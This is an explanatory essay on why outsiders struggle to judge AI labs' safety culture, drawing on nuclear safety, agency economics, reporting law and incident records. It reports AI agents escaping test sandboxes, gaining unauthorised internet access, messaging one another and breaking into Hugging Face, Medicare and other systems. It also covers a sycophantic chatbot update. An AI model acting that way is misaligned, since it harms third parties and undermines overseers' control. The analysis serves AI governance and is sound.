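# Why outsiders cannot easily observe or verify the safety culture of AI labs

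## What is safety culture, and why is it hard to see from outside?

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, usually speed, money or status. The term comes from nuclear power, but people now also apply it to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These labs test their own models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and largely decide for themselves whether the results are good enough for a release. Most of the people who bear the consequences are outsiders, who lack an employee's view of the lab. Outsiders include regulators, customers, investors, rival labs, the general public and most of the specialists who test models.

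An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident but left its meaning open. In *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention they deserve. A later version on the IAEA's *Safety Culture* web page refers to "protection and safety issues" instead of nuclear plant safety issues.

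The word "overriding" is central to this definition. The group wanted operators to declare that safety comes before production and project schedules when they conflict. An organisation under no pressure can look after safety without giving anything up, so an observer learns little from watching it then, and more when safety requires somebody to lose time or money.

The group also recognised that such a culture would be hard to judge. A questioning attitude is intangible, so they proposed to assess it by its tangible effects. They expected every organisation to read their description and reply, "But this is what we do already", so they asked more pointed questions, such as whether staff follow the procedure even when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens. Answering these questions requires talking to the staff or watching them work.

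### Artefacts, stated values and assumptions

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist, divided culture into three levels, which the IAEA applied to safety in its training guide *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002). Artefacts are what a visitor can see and hear, such as a written safety policy, an award ceremony or workers using protective equipment. Espoused values are what members say they believe, for instance that safety is the top priority or that nobody gets blamed for an honest error. The deepest level is basic assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they rarely discuss them. The guide's examples include the beliefs that a properly designed plant is inherently safe and that people have to take risks to achieve targets.

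An organisation can value safety as its top priority and still hold a conflicting assumption about production targets. When employees praise safety but take risks to meet a target, the IAEA treats the mismatch as a sign that a deeper assumption is driving their behaviour. It also warns that artefacts, the visible parts of a culture, are the easiest level to observe and the hardest to interpret. For example, managers may have set up a safety committee to hear bad news, or to avoid dealing with it themselves.

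At an AI lab, the artefacts include published policies, job titles and the safeguards built into products. Executives express the stated values in interviews and mission statements. An underlying assumption might be that any delay lets a less careful rival take the lead, or that a worrying test result is probably a fault in the test. Outsiders have plenty of material on the artefacts and stated values, but they have to infer the underlying assumptions.

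### What the labs publish

Much of that material comes in two kinds of document. One is the frontier safety policy, a lab's published account of how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) call this a safety framework in *Safety cases for frontier AI* and stress that it applies to all of a developer's frontier systems. The lab typically names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, explains how it will measure them and outlines the protections it would add above the threshold. Four companies had published a policy by October 2024. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) drew on policies from seven companies, including Microsoft and Amazon.

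A system card is the report that a lab publishes with a particular model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. It is the lab's own account of a decision it has already made, whereas the policy is a promise about future decisions. The cards vary a good deal, and Brundage and colleagues found that labs sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms, leave them unnamed, or omit details of method. Even if a lab follows its policy exactly, it would also have to justify the thresholds to show that its model is safe enough, as Buhl and colleagues point out.

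### A test result two days before a launch

In a hypothetical case, a lab plans to release a model on a Thursday. On Tuesday, an engineer reports that the model gave real help with one step of a cyberattack in 3 of 50 trials (6%). The lab's policy calls for stronger safeguards above 5%. The engineer asks for a week to do a larger run, but a product manager points out that a rival will release its own model the following Monday. A vice-president decides that three hits could easily be noise, approves the launch and postpones the larger run until afterwards. In the system card, the lab writes that it tested the model for help with cyberattacks and judged it below the threshold.

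| | What an employee can see | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| The result | 3 hits in 50 trials, above the lab's own line | One sentence in the system card |
| The objection | Who asked for more time, and why | Nothing |
| The decision | Who made it, and that the rival's date came up | A launch on schedule |
| The deferred work | The larger run, and whether anyone ever did it | Nothing |
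| The aftermath | How managers treated the engineer who objected | Nothing, unless she leaves and talks |

In a second version of the story, the vice-president leaves the decision open while a team works through the night on 500 trials and counts 12 hits, or 2.4%. The engineer withdraws her objection. The model still comes out on Thursday and the card contains the same sentence, this time on good grounds. An employee could tell the two labs apart by Wednesday morning, but a reader of the card could not, and neither lab wrote anything strictly false. The second lab could print the details of its 500 trials, but readers would depend on its willingness to do so and would still have only its word for how the run came about.

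### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows things that matter to another party who cannot check them. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) distinguished two forms of it, both involving an agent who chooses an action and a principal whose welfare depends on it. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. Arrow's examples are the care a driver takes before a collision and the diligence of a physician. With hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may see the action and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one.

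The launch story contains both forms. The 3 hits in 50 trials are hidden information, because outsiders saw the launch but couldn't judge whether it was reasonable without that number. The postponed run is hidden action, because it concerns how much care the lab took.

Outsiders usually cannot infer a lab's care from its results because, as Arrow explains, the agent's action affects the outcome without completely determining it. Let *Y* stand for how well things turn out and *e* for the care taken. More care raises the probability P(*Y* > *y* | *e*) for any given level *y*, but *Y* remains random. The careless lab in the story may run its 500 trials a month late and find that all was well.

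Hidden information and hidden action call for different remedies. Requiring labs to publish raw test results would reveal the hidden information in this case. It would not reveal that a vice-president had put off the larger run with a rival's launch date in mind, or what she would have done about a rate of 20%. Safety culture mostly involves hidden action, so outsiders would probably learn less about it from fuller system cards than they might hope, although the cards are useful.

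### Who has access to what

The public and ordinary customers have access to a lab's product and its documents. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside assessors had the same access as any user, and only a select few got early access or privileged information. Evaluators usually had "black-box" access, meaning they could send inputs to the model and read its outputs. They mainly tested what models can do and how they tend to behave, and comparatively rarely examined how the company governs risk or its safety culture. Labs could also influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information.

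There were exceptions. Some government institutes saw internal documentation and the reasoning that models write out before they answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. Most of this work still concerned models rather than the people who make decisions about them. The survey also predates the labs' 2026 pledges to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a lab with access to non-public systems, records or staff.

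Regulators have legal powers to get information from AI labs, but these yield less than one might expect. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared the rules in place in January 2026, focusing on models that labs use only internally. California's SB 53 requires labs to send the state confidential risk summaries, including a quarterly one on internal use, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires developers to register. Neither law gives officials the underlying evaluation data or an independent way to check what they receive. Under the European Union's code of practice, labs must provide a detailed report when they put a model on the market, but for purely internal systems the main document is the lab's own high-level framework. Kwon and Casper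 describe the result as circular, because regulators need information to direct their oversight but can only compel labs to provide it through oversight.

In the launch story, a Californian official would most likely read the same system card as everyone else, unless the engineer came forward, which the state's whistleblower protections might encourage her to do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, keeps inspectors at nuclear plants who have real-time access to monitoring data, so people outside the operating company can look for answers to the kind of question the IAEA's advisers posed in 1991.

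### How much insiders see

Employees know less about their organisation's culture than this section has so far assumed. Schein (2014) argued in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* that the core of a culture consists of tacit assumptions that its members have mostly stopped noticing. In his view, staff surveys mostly record how employees feel about their organisation and miss much of the rest of its culture. He preferred group interviews, in which members typically discover for themselves that their behaviour departs from their stated values.

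He describes a colleague who asks groups of workers what the important rules are, whether it is ever acceptable to break one, and why. The answers to the last question reveal the underlying assumption. In New York, workers in manholes went without their safety glasses on a hot day because the glasses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing. A questionnaire on attitudes to safety would probably not have revealed this.

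Schein also doubted that a whole organisation shares one set of assumptions about safety. He thought executives, engineers and operators each bring their own, partly from their professions. If he is right, a researcher on a lab's testing team may know her own team well and still misjudge how the executives think, and so may a former employee who speaks in public. The IAEA also lists symptoms of decline that a regulator, as an outsider, tends to notice before the staff do, such as the loss of experienced people and records, or quality-assurance staff who have low standing and whose findings are ignored by colleagues.

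The outsider's problem is therefore one of degree, but the difference is large. The regulator the IAEA describes can examine how a plant handles its audit findings, and Schein's colleague can talk to the workers in person. Few outsiders can ask anyone at an AI lab more than a question or two.

Outsiders cannot easily make up for this with measurement either. Commitment to safety is hard to count, so organisations count accidents or training courses instead, and the IAEA observes that managers soon focus on whatever brings them rewards. A lab that outsiders grade on visible indicators could improve the indicators and little else. A board or a review procedure may also have little influence on actual decisions, a gap between formal structure and practice that organisational researchers call decoupling. A careless lab can declare safety its top priority as easily as a careful one, and signalling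 theory deals with what would make such a message credible. Labs also keep much of the remaining evidence secret, sometimes for legitimate reasons. For example, they withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to build a weapon, so silence on a point is not in itself a sign of neglect.

The remaining way to judge a safety culture is by its results. The IAEA said in 1991 that a plant's safety performance reflects its culture "in the long term", and nuclear operators have a steady flow of data, such as unplanned shutdowns and radiation exposure. AI labs have a much shorter history, and the catastrophes their safety policies are meant to prevent would be rare even at a careless lab.

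## What can a lab's safety record show?

No AI lab has yet caused a catastrophe, but that is only weak evidence that the labs are careful.

Suppose that a careful lab has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year and a careless lab has a 1% chance. An outsider who cannot tell which kind she is looking at starts by giving each a probability of 50%. The careful lab gets through five years without a catastrophe with probability 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. For the careless lab the figure is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lab is careful, given five clean years, is

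0.995 / (0.995 + 0.951) ≈ 0.511

Five clean years therefore raise her probability that the lab is careful from 50% to about 51%. She would need about 77 clean years to think "careful" twice as likely as "careless", and about 243 to be 90% sure. Pooling the records of five labs would bring her to 56%, but only if she assumes that all five are equally careful. A single catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late to prevent the harm. Because a catastrophe is ten times as likely at the careless lab, it would raise her probability of "careless" from 50% to about 91%.

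Without assuming a prior, one can still calculate which levels of risk a clean record rules out. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of *n* clean years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after *n* clean years, one can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% takes about 300 clean years, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. The approximation is poor for only five years, but the exact calculation shows that five clean years rule out only yearly risks above 45%.

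Both calculations also assume the risk stays constant. Labs release more capable models every few months, so even a long clean record would mostly cover systems they no longer use.

### Near misses

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, happen more often than catastrophes and so should reveal more. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe. On average, the careful lab then has one every ten years and the careless lab has one every year. An outsider who could see every near miss, and saw none in five years, could be about 99% sure the lab was careful.

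But a near miss enters the record only if somebody at the lab notices and reports it. If the careful lab notices and reports 90% of its near misses and the careless lab 10%, they report 0.09 and 0.10 a year. Five years without a report would then bring the outsider's estimate back to 51%, which makes the lack of reports no more informative than the absence of catastrophes. If the careless lab reported only 5%, its record would look better than the careful lab's.

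Amy Edmondson found a similar pattern in hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer medication errors, but they had higher error rates. According to Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson studied eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They counted preventable errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so, and found rates from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists returned a survey about their unit.

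Across the eight units, detected error rates tended to be higher where staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match) and where they thought their unit performed better (0.76). A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. This ranking also closely matched the ranking by error rate, with one unit out of place.

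Edmondson argued that a detected error rate reflects both the errors people make and their willingness to report them. Her argument is supported by how the errors were found. The manager's coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but only 0.31 with errors that the investigators also found in the charts, which was too weak to be statistically significant with eight units. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

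The study shows that a ranking by reported errors could badly mislead a patient choosing a hospital. It does not show that the open units made fewer mistakes. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones, and eight units is a small sample. Staff may also report only a tiny fraction of errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a comparison at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for each one that staff reported.

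Edmondson told Harvard Magazine in *Secret Errors Kill* that the differences arose within small work groups, not from organisational culture, since units in the same hospital varied widely. If labs are similar, a company-wide incident count mixes teams that report everything with teams that report very little.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several labs found that their agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards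 switched off, and they attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test.

Anthropic then searched its records and found three intrusions. Meta made a similar admission (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). When KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in late July, Google DeepMind had disclosed nothing comparable, though KQED cautioned that this did not mean nothing had happened there. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The agent had entered a statistics portal.

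| Lab and target | Date of event | Date the lab learned of it | Date of disclosure | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20, after warning signs from May | July 16 (attack), July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 24, Australian time | Australia's prime minister |
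| Anthropic: three organisations | April onwards | July 23–24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Meta: real-world systems | Axios gives no date | Axios gives no date | After July 21, by August 26 | Meta |
| Google | None disclosed by late July, according to KQED | – | – | – |

OpenAI has the most known incidents, and the table does not include all of them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, mentions that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, which became public only when Reuters reported it in September. The counts depend heavily on who looked for incidents. Anthropic's count was zero until July 23, although the earliest intrusion dated from April. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the company started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure and had identified all three incidents by the following day. Chan (2026) reported in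 *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three victims had not noticed anything. Anthropic's record was clean for about three months because nobody had checked, and a lab that still has not checked would also have a clean record.

Comparing rates instead of counts would be fairer, but the labs have not measured the same thing. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six were affected, or about 1 in 23,500, according to figures from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports, so it included much ordinary training as well as tests of hacking ability. The rule of three is still useful for reviews this large. If Anthropic had found no affected runs, it could have put the risk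 below about 1 in 47,000 per run, provided that the runs were independent and its reviewers could recognise an intrusion.

Some incidents also reveal more about a testing contractor than about a lab. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that its models had broken into a real website during tests run by Irregular, a security company that had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet. Irregular had related incidents with other labs' models in the same environment. In a separate evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, 2 of 19 unsanctioned events involved an OpenAI model. The other 17 involved a lab that OpenAI did not name, so readers of its post could not tell which lab's record they belonged to.

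Public incident databases mostly collect what has already become public, so they do not solve this problem. The largest, the AI Incident Database, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues examined it in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), but it covered only tangible harms from deployed systems, such as chatbot failures, and did not track near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that does list the Anthropic intrusions, in an entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The entry's summary is AI-generated, and outsiders would probably not have known about the intrusions if Anthropic had kept quiet.

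### Speed and manner of disclosure

Speed of disclosure looks more promising than the incident count because it reflects a choice the lab made, but it varied more between OpenAI's two cases than between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI went public one day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic took three days to tell the affected organisations and six to tell the public. In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify the Australian agency responsible, and the public heard about it two weeks after that.

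Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI could expect investigators to trace the agents eventually. Anthropic could more easily have stayed silent, because two of its victims had noticed nothing. Its disclosure is therefore somewhat better evidence of openness, although OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier had made confessing easier.

The Medicare case is harder to judge. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the manner of the notification unacceptable, while the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI had written to the agency's mailbox for security tips from the public. This was an odd way to tell a government that OpenAI's own agent had broken in, though it may be a normal way to report a flaw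 in somebody's software. Some of the delay was on the Australian side. According to the emails and messages that Information Age describes, the agency took nearly 36 hours to notice the email and nine days to inform the prime minister's office, and government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI could also have told nobody, and an outsider cannot know how often a lab has done that.

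### How staff treated the warnings

The most useful evidence about safety culture from that summer concerns what people at OpenAI did before anyone outside was affected. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a series of warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and getting internet access that they were not supposed to have.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that they did not need to stop it.
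- On July 5, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down the same day and put new restrictions in place.
- On July 7, the evaluations resumed. The next day agents reached the internet again, and within a week they were inside Hugging Face.

The IAEA's advisers wanted to know whether staff stop and think when something unforeseen happens, and these events give a partial answer. The responders acted quickly on July 5, when the damage was plain, but were less cautious on June 27, when it was ambiguous. OpenAI also concedes that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know at the time how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May. The company says some of these signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight does make the pattern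 look more obvious than it was, particularly since large computer networks produce many alerts that turn out not to matter.

Outsiders know most of this because OpenAI chose to publish it. The company also brought in METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May. It also reports that the two organisations agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Outsiders could therefore learn much more from their report about the agents than about the managers.

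Publishing the timeline made OpenAI look worse than a lab that had ignored similar warnings and kept quiet. Edmondson found the same problem in hospitals. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not.

### What the law requires labs to report

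Mandatory reporting could reduce this disadvantage, but the existing rules cover very little of what happened in 2026. The 15-day deadline in California's SB 53, in force since January, runs from the discovery of a "critical safety incident", which developers of the largest models must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out four kinds of incident that qualify:

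- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

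Three of the four categories require actual harm. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories this way to address opponents' concerns, and had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

At a hearing on August 10, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena consider this arguable because the fourth category might apply. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, and the company had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not deception. But it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every means available, and it is even harder to show that an attack with limited damage demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a lab has to answer such questions before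 it knows whether to report, even though reports are meant to help answer them. The state office told critics that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair description of the law, but it means that an absence of reports in California would be weak evidence of how many near misses the labs have had.

The public also would not see a report if a lab filed one. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, exempts incident reports from public records requests. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from 2027 the emergency office must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. A report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A lab could provide all of this without mentioning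 that its staff had seen the same behaviour a month before.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. It defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the faster deadline will apply to the same narrow set of events. Illinois's SB 315 also uses this definition.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office, but not to the public. Its code of practice allows 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the type of harm, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an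 internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an internal prototype, so OpenAI might still have had to report that model's part in it.

State attorneys general can demand more information than any of these reports would contain. Alabama's has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and California's has opened an investigation. But they can only pursue incidents they have heard of. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

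Arnold and Llerena would require labs to report unexpected events and security failures even when nobody has been hurt, and would give officials the power to ask how long a lab took to detect a problem and whether it had seen similar ones before. Kolt and colleagues proposed that labs share reports of near misses with governments, independent experts and one another, and that only labs that contribute should receive other labs' reports. Either scheme would reveal more about safety culture than the present rules. Arnold and Llerena would also let labs anonymise and combine some of their reports, so that nobody suffers for having found a problem. Edmondson's results suggest that this would lead to more reports, but the public could not tell which lab the anonymised ones came from.

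## Do product failures reveal how a lab handles catastrophic risk?

Outsiders can see for themselves when a chatbot starts flattering its users or praising Hitler. But most such failures do limited harm, and it is unclear whether a lab that botches a chatbot update would also be careless with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

Product failures may reveal how a lab handles catastrophic risk because the same executives make the release decisions about both, under pressure from the same rivals, and may use a single release process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes putting a new model through automated tests, hands-on checks by experienced staff, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. The safety evaluations include a check for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the people who make the final decision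 tend to dismiss doubtful results when the product looks good, they may also dismiss doubtful results about catastrophic risk.

On the other hand, different teams may run the tests for extreme risks and apply stricter rules. At OpenAI, the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, while the company used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Popular products also have more failures because more people use them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If a chatbot did something outrageous in one conversation in a million, and each user had one conversation a week, ChatGPT would have 500 such failures a week, while a rival with 500,000 users would have one every two weeks.

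A lab may also have good reason to fix some harms after release. It can withdraw a chatbot update within a day or so, and ordinary use reveals problems that its tests miss. Once somebody has instructions for a weapon, however, the lab cannot take them back. A lab could therefore be relaxed about a chatbot's tone and strict about biology without being inconsistent, although people who use the chatbot experience the harms until the lab fixes them.

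How far a failure should move an outsider depends on how much more often it happens at careless labs than at careful ones. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a lab is careless or careful about its products, and that 60% of careless labs and 50% of careful labs would have a certain failure in a given year. Once she sees the failure, the probability that the lab is careless is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.50) ≈ 0.55

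If only 20% of careful labs would have had the failure, the probability is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75

The ratio between the two percentages, called the likelihood ratio, has risen from 1.2 to 3. The formula does not include how serious the failure was, so a scandal that half of all careful labs would also have had is weak evidence.

She still has to infer how the lab handles catastrophic risk from how it handles products. Suppose that 70% of labs that are careless about products are also careless about catastrophic risk, compared with 30% of labs that are careful about products. If she is 75% confident that the lab is careless about products, the probability that it is careless about catastrophic risk is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60%. If she is 55% confident, it is about 52%. If the two kinds of care were unrelated, she would learn nothing about the lab's handling of catastrophic risk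 from a product failure. There are too few AI labs to measure this relationship directly, but researchers have studied a similar one in other industries.

### Minor injuries and major accidents

In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich, who worked on industrial safety, concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. Many safety managers took this "safety triangle" to mean that small and large accidents have similar causes, so preventing the small ones would also prevent the large ones.

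Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested part of this idea on 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Mines with more incidents in one year were more likely to have a fatal accident in the next, but much of the effect disappeared when Yorio and Moore accounted for the hours worked at each mine and the other types of incident.

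| One more of these in a year | Multiplies the odds of a fatal accident next year by | After adjusting for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Larger mines had more incidents of every kind, just as a chatbot with more users has more public failures. After the adjustment, events without injury still slightly predicted deaths, while most injuries did not. Yorio and Moore speculate that these events had more in common with fatal accidents, but they did not test whether the causes were the same. About 75% of the events were unplanned falls of rock from a mine's roof or face, which could easily have killed someone. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a follow-up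 on data from the same agency, also found that lesser incidents can predict deaths in the following year, with significant caveats.

The evidence from construction is less favourable. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed monthly records from ten companies and found no association between deaths and the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. It concluded that the two follow different patterns and happen for different reasons. But it also found that 96–98% of the variation in the rate was random, and that predicting a company's future rate reasonably well took at least 100 months of data. A modest link between such a noisy measure and something as rare as a death would be hard to detect, so the result is better evidence against using injury rates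 to judge a company than against injuries and deaths having any shared cause.

Chemical plants are probably a closer comparison, because a plant can have few injuries and still blow up. *Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) compared American plants' occupational injuries and illnesses with their major accidents from 1996 to 2000. The association was weak, according to a Chinese-language blog post about the paper, *落實日常安全管理就能夠預防重大意外事故發生嗎?* (2011). A former General Motors safety director told Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that he had a similar impression in the late 1980s. He said that the hazards that killed workers had nothing to do with those that caused sprains and strains, and that managers' faith in the triangle made it hard to convince them of this.

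These findings conflict less than the argument over the triangle suggests. General injury rates do little to predict deaths after adjusting for the size of the operation, but events that closely resemble a fatal accident may predict them better. The 2026 incidents in which agents broke into other organisations' systems resemble a catastrophe more closely than a chatbot flattering people does, so they may reveal more about how a lab handles catastrophic risk. A flattering chatbot could still be informative if it got past people or procedures that the lab also relies on to prevent a catastrophe.

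### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

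The failure itself shows that OpenAI's tests did not stop the release of a model with an obvious flaw. This could easily happen to a careful lab. The flaw seems to have come from OpenAI's combination of several changes that each looked beneficial. One change trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's explanation, published a week later, is more revealing. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in the trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and now calls this "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, read this as the company putting automated tests and user trials ahead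 of its hands-on checks, which he considered the biggest miss (Willison, 2025).

The trial was also a poor check on this flaw because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had probably made the model more flattering. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to get good ratings.

In OpenAI's defence, the warning was vague. None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, yet its release process had no test for it. OpenAI could also have taken a few more days to find out what was bothering the testers, as the more careful lab in the launch story did, but its account does not mention this option.

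All this suggests that in April 2025, OpenAI gave too little weight to a vague warning when its numbers looked good. That could matter for catastrophic risk too, because early signs of a new danger are often vague. The staff who decided in June 2026 that an alert about OpenAI's agents did not require them to stop the test also faced an ambiguous warning, though they were making a different kind of decision. The April 2025 episode is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model clearly crossed one of the company's thresholds for biological or cyber risk. OpenAI says that it has always given proper weight to hands-on testing in red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and in high-level safety checks, but outsiders cannot easily confirm this.

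OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates, which it had not done in April. These promises make a similar failure in future easier to interpret, because the company could no longer say that nobody had thought to test for it.

### xAI's Grok

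In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its public replies to users on X, Elon Musk's social network. xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that steer its answers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. This time xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

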